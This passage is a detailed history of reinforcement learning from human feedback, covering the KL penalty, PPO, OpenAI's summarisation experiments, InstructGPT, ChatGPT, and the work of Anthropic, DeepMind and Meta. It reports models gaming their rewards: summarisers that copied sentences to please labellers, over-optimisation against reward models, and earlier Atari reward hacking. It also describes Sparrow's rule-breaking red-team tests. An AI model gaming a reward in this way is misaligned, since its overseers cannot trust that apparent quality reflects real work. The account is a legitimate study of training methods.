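| 0.1 | 99.96% |

Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 or 0.03 for summaries, and for stories they adjusted it during training to hold the total drift at a chosen level. Their policies stopped well short of the theoretical optimum, but the formula shows that the method reweights answers the original model could already have given. This fits Lambert's view that training after pretraining mostly draws out existing abilities.

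The penalty discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In the story tasks, the labellers judged only mood or description, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent and on the subject.

### Two parts with other origins

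Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), a project by researchers at Google Brain and several universities to generate melodies and drug-like molecules. A network that had learned to predict the next note wrote tunes that wandered, so the researchers rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the trained one for departing from it, so that it would not forget what it had learned from real music. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing. The mathematics came from KL control, an older branch of control theory.

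Jaques and colleagues argued that designers often cannot fully trust a hand-written reward, which is also the starting point of the safety argument. But they were concerned about models generating bad music and invalid molecules, and gave no reason connected with the risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI itself developed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that adjusted the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) sought a simpler but equally reliable alternative to trust region policy optimisation, which the 2017 experiment had used for its simulated robots. PPO reuses each batch of experience several times, which saves data but can push the policy much too far.

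PPO addresses this by not rewarding large changes. Suppose the policy chose a token that had a 10% probability, and the answer was good. With the usual limit of 20%, PPO rewards raising that probability to 12% but gives no reward for raising it further until the policy has written new answers. On seven simulated-robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result was 1, training with this limit averaged 0.82 and training without it averaged −0.39. Unlike this limit, which applies to each round of training, the KL penalty restrains the total drift from the original model.

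Schulman and colleagues said they wanted PPO to be simple, efficient and reliable. They tested it on robots and Atari games and did not mention safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, quotes an OpenAI post explaining that PPO became the company's default algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well. The safety team therefore adopted an algorithm that the rest of the company was already using. PPO also proved replaceable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and it matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single questions.

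Safety was therefore not the reason for either part. Ziegler and colleagues described their work as a straightforward application of reward learning to language, and did not claim to have invented new techniques for each task. Their contribution was to combine a large pretrained model, a reward learned from human comparisons and a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, and to find out what went wrong.

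### Summaries that mostly copied

What went wrong was clearest in summarisation. The team trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, using 60,000 comparisons for each. New judgments arrived throughout training, and the system refitted the reward model 19 times along the way. In the final test, judges chose between the trained model's summary and an alternative:

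| Alternative | Trained model preferred, Reddit | Trained model preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the text, which was a suspicious result. The researchers found that it was mostly copying. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source. It copied with some skill, almost never starting with the "hi" or "hello" that opened some Reddit posts, but the original model also skipped such greetings.

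The one advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model for statements that the source did not support. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which often swapped names or merged separate sentences into false ones. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying was an easy way to satisfy them.

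This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy. When choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers missed the problem during training because judgments were arriving too quickly to check carefully.

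The failure differs from the reward hacking in the Atari experiments, where policies exploited mistakes in a frozen reward model. Here the reward model seems to have predicted the labellers' judgments fairly well, but the labellers were rewarding the wrong thing, so fresh human feedback could not correct it. Christiano had described this weakness in 2014, when he wrote that an approval-directed machine would do only what looked good to its overseer.

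One code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers disliked. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model wrote fluent English that earned the worst possible ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

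### Better judges and larger models

A year later the team returned to Reddit posts with larger models and a different way of managing its labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts, then applied RLHF.

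The researchers stopped collecting judgments continuously. They sent labellers large batches instead and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the work. They paid by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, sometimes discussed disagreements in video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers also had to write down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one set of summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, against 73% for researchers with one another. (These were choices between two texts, for which guessing gives 50%.)

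The results were much stronger. Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only imitated examples. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, and 45% of its summaries got full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the users' summaries. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news, and they were nearly as good as those from a model of the same size that had been trained on news.

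Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for this, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the users' about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

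Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimisation. They trained several policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had people judge the results. The summaries improved with a little training but got worse with more, even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest. Optimising for ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, also improved the summaries at first and then made them worse, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level, so the learned reward was the better target.

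This work took far more computing and labour than the Atari experiments. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor, and labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The researchers could not afford an important control, which was to pay people to write an equivalent number of high-quality summaries and train a model to imitate them. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF beat imitation of what Reddit users had written, but not that it would have beaten imitation of carefully written examples.

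The team said it was motivated partly by "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but the researchers expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also wrote that the method could work for any task in which people can compare results, including dialogue, and warned that someone could use it to make a model more manipulative. According to Christiano, the work by then seemed ready for use in products, and some of the team began applying it to them.

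### Did OpenAI scale up its models for RLHF?

In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei later called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models "weren't smart enough" for it. If he is right, the safety researchers' influence extends to the creation of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they deserve more of both the credit and the blame.

Some earlier evidence supports Amodei's account. The 2017 prototype had failed with small language models, so the team had a reason to want better ones. In 2019, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", and that it should be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He gave this reason three years before ChatGPT, when RLHF was not yet famous, although Hao published the remark only later, in a book.

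Three of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper on human preferences (Amodei, Radford and Jeffrey Wu) had also worked on the GPT-2 paper, and five of the eight went on to co-write the GPT-3 paper. The experiments of 2020 confirmed that size helped. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, a larger gain than came from doubling the number of comparisons. But those results could not have motivated GPT-3, because OpenAI had already built it.

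But "the whole reason" is too strong, even as a description of Amodei's own thinking. Another co-founder replied in the same conversation that the safety team had also worked on scaling because forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that his group at OpenAI had held two beliefs: that models would keep improving almost without end as computing power increased, and that they needed something in addition to scale. There he presented safety as something to add to scaling, not as the purpose of scaling. He had said something similar in a podcast in March 2022, before ChatGPT. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes him describing the group's bet as "scaling plus safety", with scaling as a big part of the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

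Other people at OpenAI had their own reasons for wanting larger language models. According to Hao's book, Radford was pursuing his own line of research, and his first GPT model had worked well enough to justify a larger one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to test his belief that transformers would keep improving with scale. Greg Brockman hoped to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. Hao also reports that Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, and wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible to extend OpenAI's lead. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the case for scaling, while many others inside and outside the company had not.

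The sizes of the models also suggest that OpenAI built them for more than one purpose. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the largest policy in the 2020 summarisation experiments. Those experiments were already so expensive that the team may have been unable to use a bigger model, but OpenAI clearly had uses for GPT-3 that did not depend on RLHF. The titles of the GPT papers support this too. They describe GPT-2 as an "unsupervised multitask learner" and GPT-3 as a "few-shot learner", meaning a model that can pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training.

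The most defensible version of the claim is that RLHF gave Amodei and some of his colleagues one reason to build larger language models, at a company where influential people already wanted to build them. Even that version matters for the argument over blame. In a 2023 defense of RLHF, Christiano wrote that safety researchers' involvement in training language models was a better case against them than their work on human feedback.

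## InstructGPT, ChatGPT and adoption across the industry

After the summarisation experiments of 2020, some members of OpenAI's safety team began applying RLHF to the company's products. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on those experiments, came to lead this effort. By Christiano's account it became a separate team, but a footnote to the team's main paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, with Lowe and Jan Leike as team leads. Christiano is a co-author, although he had left OpenAI before the paper appeared.

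The product was OpenAI's API, which let other companies send text to a language model and get text back. GPT-3 tended to continue the text of a customer's request instead of carrying it out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what text would come next on a web page. The new model, InstructGPT, wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

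### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, choosing people who did well on a test of how they handled sensitive subjects and spotted harmful text. The training used three sets of prompts:

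| Step | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers from the models |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 direct instructions, so the contractors had written the first prompts used to train that earlier version. Summarisation, the team's previous subject, made up only 4% of customers' requests. Nearly half were for new text, such as stories.

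A contractor who ranks four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and one who ranks nine produces 36, so 33,000 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together, which also saved a great deal of computing because the model had to process each answer only once.

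OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the largest InstructGPT policy. A 175-billion-parameter reward model would have needed far more compute, and its training could be unstable.

The researchers applied the reinforcement learning recipe from the summarisation work, PPO with a KL penalty, to customers' prompts, which covered a wider range of tasks. As a side effect, the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

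They reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The policy then had to maximise

average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] + γ × average of log π(x)

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, where ρ is now the probability of the answer under the supervised model. In the second part, x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, π(x) is the probability that the policy gives to that passage, and γ sets the weight of this part. OpenAI thus kept training the policy to predict ordinary text while training it to satisfy the contractors. With a suitable γ, most of the losses disappeared and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests.

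This training took far less compute than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations a second) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### A small model beats a large one

The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time.

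GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of good answers, so the researchers also tested it that way. Two of them competed for an hour each to find the best opening text, as scored by the reward model. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time against GPT-3 prompted this way.

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the improvement. The contractors liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with the prepared opening, then the supervised model, and they liked the models trained with reinforcement learning best. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time. However, InstructGPT used more human work, because it was trained with the contractors' rankings as well as all the written answers used for the supervised model. The comparison therefore does not show how much the supervised model would have improved if the contractors had spent the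 ranking hours writing more answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested an alternative from outside the safety teams. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions. The resulting models did slightly worse than OpenAI's own supervised model, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to them in nearly four out of five comparisons. Most academic tasks have answers a computer can mark, such as the correct category for a text. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, for which human judgment was the obvious measure of success.

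The safety results were less impressive. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did, and it was no less biased. The researchers, who had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they followed harmful instructions.

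Some faults came directly from the feedback. One prompt asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their instruction to contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. As with the copied summaries of 2019, a reward model can predict its judges' preferences well and still train a model to behave in ways its developers did not want.

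Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This partly answers the earlier worry that a model might satisfy only its own labellers, though the new contractors came from the same two companies. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim to have captured human values in general. Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and the first people on OpenAI's customer waiting list were its own employees.

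### The stated purpose

Ouyang and colleagues called the research part of a "broader research program to align AI systems with human intentions". They conceded that work on current models does not address problems that would arise only with superhuman ones. But they argued that this work showed which methods succeeded in practice, and pointed out that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling would all use RLHF as a building block. InstructGPT therefore counts as safety-motivated work on both criteria: its makers' stated reasons and the team they belonged to.

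They were just as open about its commercial value. They wrote that, for the tasks customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They also distinguished their work from the ordinary practice of fine-tuning a model on human data for one company's needs, because they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. The commercial and alignment aims were almost impossible to separate in this project, because the main measure of alignment was how much contractors liked the answers to customers' prompts, which is also a reasonable measure of a good product.

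### The release of January 2022

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product, and named RLHF as the core technique. Customers had been able to use test versions for more than a year.

However, the models that customers received were different from the ones in the paper. OpenAI said in a footnote to the announcement that it had trained them on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later disclosed that this method was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had given the top score of 7 out of 7. The method used no reward model or reinforcement learning, so it was not RLHF in the usual sense, although many people outside the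 company had assumed for months that it was. OpenAI used a reward model and PPO for a later model in the same series, text-davinci-003.

The first commercial success of the safety team's work thus depended on human judgments, but it may not have depended on reinforcement learning. This is uncertain because the top-scoring answers came from a mixture of earlier models, and OpenAI did not specify how it had trained them.

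### ChatGPT

ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and this time the public product used the full method. OpenAI (2022) announced that it had trained the chatbot by RLHF, with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly different data. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. To train the reward model, it took messages from conversations between trainers and the chatbot, had the model write alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

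OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers, but it also traced several of ChatGPT's faults to its training. The chatbot was often long-winded because of over-optimisation and because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The safety team had measured both problems in its summaries two years earlier. ChatGPT also gave confident wrong answers, which the company attributed to the lack of a source of truth in reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate human-written answers had a related weakness, because the best answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows.

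ChatGPT's list of contributors connects it to the earlier safety work, though the link to the 2017 experiment was loose by then. John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO and co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is listed first. The list also includes ten of InstructGPT's 20 authors and three people who had worked on the 2020 summaries (Lowe, Long Ouyang and Chelsea Voss). Leike is the only one of the 2017 paper's six authors to appear. Most of the other 76 people on the list had no part in any of those papers. There is dispute over how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much from its chat format or a better underlying model.

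### Anthropic

Other laboratories were already using the method before ChatGPT appeared. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company published its groundwork that December. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to build an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They warned that difficulty controlling AI might have devastating results if future systems were more powerful and more widely used.

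"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" did not yet use reinforcement learning. Its simplest technique was to put a 4,600-word text, containing 14 invented dialogues with a well-behaved assistant, in front of every conversation. The researchers then trained the model to respond as if that text were always there, which they called context distillation. They also compared models that rank answers with models that imitate good ones. Ranking worked much better where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, but little or no better where an answer simply passes or fails, as with computer programs.

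RLHF came four months later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. For about five weeks, the researchers updated the model roughly once a week and gave the workers the new version, so that new comparisons came from the improved model.

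OpenAI had screened its labellers and given them detailed instructions. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and judged them on their writing rather than on their choices. The workers and the researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would have produced 50%. The resulting model was still much better than the model that had only the prepared dialogues.

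Bai and colleagues also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did far worse than chance at recognising harmless answers, and vice versa, so they trained on both kinds of comparison together. Honesty was even harder to achieve. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about American presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and the other giving a fluent explanation with subtle errors, and the reward model scored the fluent one much higher. Workers, who were not expected to check facts, often chose replies with broken web links.

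For companies, the most attractive finding was that RLHF appeared to barely reduce models' abilities. Small models got worse at standard tests, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters mostly improved. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without such training. Four years earlier, the DeepMind group had hoped for aligned agents that would perform no worse than others, and these results suggested that this might be possible, at least for chatbots.

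Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, worked on both projects. So did Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with Amodei, and Jack Clark, who had written with Amodei about the boat that went in circles.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's link to this work was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's first large project on RLHF for language. In March 2022, he and his DeepMind colleagues introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that supports its answers with quotations, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022). They trained it by reinforcement learning from human preferences so that people could check its claims more easily. Jacob Menick, the paper's first author, was later listed among the contributors to ChatGPT.

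*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) introduced the chatbot Sparrow in September. The researchers thought that one overall preference gave too little information about what had gone wrong, so they wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, people chose the best of several replies. In another, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgment and combined their scores for reinforcement learning with A2C, the algorithm used in the 2017 Atari experiments.

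People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient in 78% of cases. But the rules applied to single conversations, and the training could worsen biases that showed up only across many conversations.

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presented human feedback as necessary for making chatbots safer. Most of the rules for its chatbot, Sparrow, concerned familiar harms, such as stereotypes and bad financial advice. For the longer term, Glaese and colleagues suggested that later systems might use debate, which Irving had proposed in 2018, to help people judge their answers. According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, the company regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for the public.

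### Adoption beyond the safety teams

Human feedback was spreading faster than reinforcement learning. Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, two other 2022 chatbots, learned from people's ratings of their conversations. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that neither was trained on comparisons between answers or with reinforcement learning. LaMDA instead used supervised learning and ranked possible replies before giving one.

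By July 2023, Meta had changed course and released Llama 2, a family of models that anyone could download, with chat versions trained with RLHF. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) noted that several public models already matched GPT-3 but could not replace products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which their developers had fine-tuned heavily on human preferences. This fine-tuning "greatly enhances their usability and safety", they wrote, but it was expensive and companies seldom explained it in enough detail for others to repeat.

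Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, then used rejection sampling, and then PPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, the reward model picks the best, and the model is trained to imitate it. This resembles OpenAI's training on answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7, except that a reward model chooses the answers. Meta kept collecting comparisons as the chatbot improved, so that the reward model would not have to score answers unlike any in its training data. That problem had ruined some of the Pong experiments in 2017.

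| Published | System | Reinforcement learning on human comparisons | People from earlier safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | InstructGPT on OpenAI's API | No | Leike, Lowe |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT in the paper | Yes | Christiano, Leike, Lowe, Schulman |
| March 2022 | DeepMind's GopherCite | Yes | Irving |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | Yes | Amodei, Brown, Clark, Olah |
| September 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow | Yes | Irving |
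| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | Leike, Lowe, Schulman |
| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | Yes | None |

In 2022, RLHF spread mostly through people who had worked on it for safety reasons. Llama 2 is the first system in the table with none of them among its authors. Touvron and colleagues said they hoped openness would help alignment research, but in their introduction they justify the work by the usefulness and everyday safety of chatbots and do not mention the risks of much more advanced AI. Meta learned the method from published papers and could see from a competitor's product that the effort was worthwhile.

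### What replaced parts of the method

Since then, developers have found substitutes for each of the main parts of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, avoids the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by using the formula for where training with a KL penalty would end, in which an answer's final probability π is proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). Turned round, the formula gives the reward that a policy implicitly assigns to an answer, which is β log(π/ρ) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels, leaving

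gap = β [log(π_A/ρ_A) − log(π_B/ρ_B)]

Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The reward gap is then 0.1 × ln(4), or 0.14, which means a 53% chance that a person prefers A. A 73% chance requires a gap of 1, so A's probability relative to B's would have to grow about 22,000-fold. For a 100-token answer, this takes an increase of only about 10.5% in the probability of each token.

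Another variation, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced human judges with an AI system when training a model to be harmless. The AI system chose between answers according to a list of written principles. The researchers still used people's comparisons to make the model helpful, and the rest of the method stayed much the same.

Training on checkable answers needs neither a judge nor a reward model. A program checks whether a mathematics solution is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a rule for the score. Researchers developed RLHF to avoid needing such a rule, but ordinary reinforcement learning suits tasks where one exists. This division between tasks with and without a scoring rule fits what Askell and colleagues found in 2021 about where learning from rankings helps.

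### Human comparisons in 2026

In February 2026, Lambert described RLHF as one part of post-training, which is developers' term for nearly everything they do to a model after pretraining. He divided post-training into three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and use the right format. Preference fine-tuning adjusts its style and other qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in ability. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the newest kind, improves performance in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

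RLHF dominates the second kind. According to Lambert, it attracted much of the interest in post-training as a whole in early 2023. His three standard examples of post-training recipes show how the field has changed since then. The first is InstructGPT. The other two, Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its reasoning, rely on checkable answers as well as preferences.

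He thinks developers need preference training. After ChatGPT appeared, many papers reported that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning could achieve nearly the same results, but later research repeatedly found that RLHF and related methods were essential to the best performance. He also reports that what a model learns through RLHF carries over to new subjects much better than what it learns by imitating examples. However, RLHF takes more money, computing and time, and the bias towards long answers that OpenAI noticed in its summaries remains a known problem.

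Comparisons between answers still shape how a chatbot explains something, how warm it is, and which of two acceptable answers it gives. AI systems now judge many answers alongside people. Companies keep much of their training private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the judging people still do.

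## Whether the method would have been adopted without safety researchers

Before 2023, every laboratory that trained chatbots with RLHF had people from the early safety teams working on those chatbots. These researchers may have sped up the method's adoption, or it may never have been adopted without them. If another company would have built much the same thing a year or two later, the safety researchers mainly changed the timing. That would still matter a good deal to anyone who thinks the world needs time to prepare for powerful AI.

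### Human feedback on translations, conversations and summaries

Machine translation researchers had a practical reason to want human feedback, since a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a professional can write one. Facebook already invited users to rate its translations from one to five stars. In July 2017, a month after OpenAI and DeepMind announced their results on games and robots, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) called translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". It used the phrase four years before the Anthropic paper that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for it.

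Their program first learned to translate from example translations. It then made one attempt at each new sentence, received a single score, and adjusted itself with a version of A2C, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments. The researchers simulated human ratings by distorting BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version. They rounded the scores into a few grades, made them harsher or more generous, and added random noise modelled on real judgments of 7,200 sentences. With undistorted scores, one round of training raised BLEU on unseen text by 1.82 points for German to English and 0.86 for Chinese to English. On the sentences used in training, noise as large as that in the real judgments cut the gains by about 30%.

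Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, used real people. They had 16 university students rate 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale and 14 compare them in pairs. They then fitted reward models to the judgments and trained a translation program against them:

| Training | BLEU on test sentences |
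|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 |
| Directly on the students' ratings, with no reward model | 27.5 |
| Against a reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Against a reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

The gains were small. Imitating professional translations of similar material would have added as much as 7 points, and the reward models also needed 90,000 automatically scored translations to keep them from overfitting to so few human judgments. Still, the design is recognisably RLHF, and it appeared more than a year before OpenAI published anything similar on text. Kreutzer and colleagues also kept the program's output close to what it usually produced, so that the reward model would not have to score unfamiliar translations. OpenAI later used the KL penalty partly for the same purpose.

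The study drew partly on the safety teams' work, because its method of learning from comparisons came from the 2017 paper. But its best result came from ordinary regression on ratings.

A commercial failure had partly prompted this work. In an earlier trial on an e-commerce site, researchers tried to improve translations of product titles using 148,000 star ratings from users, but the ratings did not help. Kreutzer and colleagues blamed unreliable judgments. The trial shows that business reasons alone could lead a company to try learning from human feedback, but also that the company could get nothing useful and have little reason to persist. OpenAI's safety team had a similar disappointment in 2019, when its model learned to copy sentences, but it spent another year improving how it managed its labellers.

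OpenAI had taken the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques's Sequence Tutor, and in 2019 she applied it to conversation. She and her colleagues had people chat with dialogue programs, then scored the recorded conversations by signs that people had enjoyed them, such as positive sentiment in their replies, so nobody had to compare answers. They trained new programs on the recordings, using the scores as rewards and penalizing drift from the original model. In live conversations, the new programs did significantly better than programs trained by earlier methods of learning from fixed recordings.

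In September 2019, the same month OpenAI published its GPT-2 experiments, Böhm and colleagues released *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summariser by reinforcement learning. People rated its summaries more highly than those from a system trained to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The German Research Foundation partly funded the work. The paper cites the study by Kreutzer and colleagues and APRIL, an earlier system that learned to summarise from a user's preferences.

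These groups wanted better translations, conversations and summaries. By the end of 2019 they had tried most of what OpenAI's safety team was trying on text, so it is very unlikely that the idea would have been lost without that team. However, none of them had trained a general-purpose language model, and they had collected only hundreds or low thousands of human judgments, while OpenAI collected tens of thousands. Their work is good evidence that someone would eventually have applied human feedback to large language models, but weak evidence about when that would have happened.

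### Why nobody else did it first

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020 and released ChatGPT 29 months later. If RLHF was an obvious way to turn such a model into a product, other companies had time to use it. Anthropic and DeepMind both trained chatbots with RLHF in 2022, but their teams included people who had worked on the method at OpenAI. The lack of any comparable effort elsewhere is the best evidence that the safety researchers sped up its adoption.

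Google's LaMDA is the most useful comparison. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and LaMDA, announced in 2021, had up to 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion. Paid workers judged whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Google used these judgments in supervised fine-tuning to train the model to both write and score replies. LaMDA then generated several candidate replies, discarded those with poor safety scores and returned the best of the rest.

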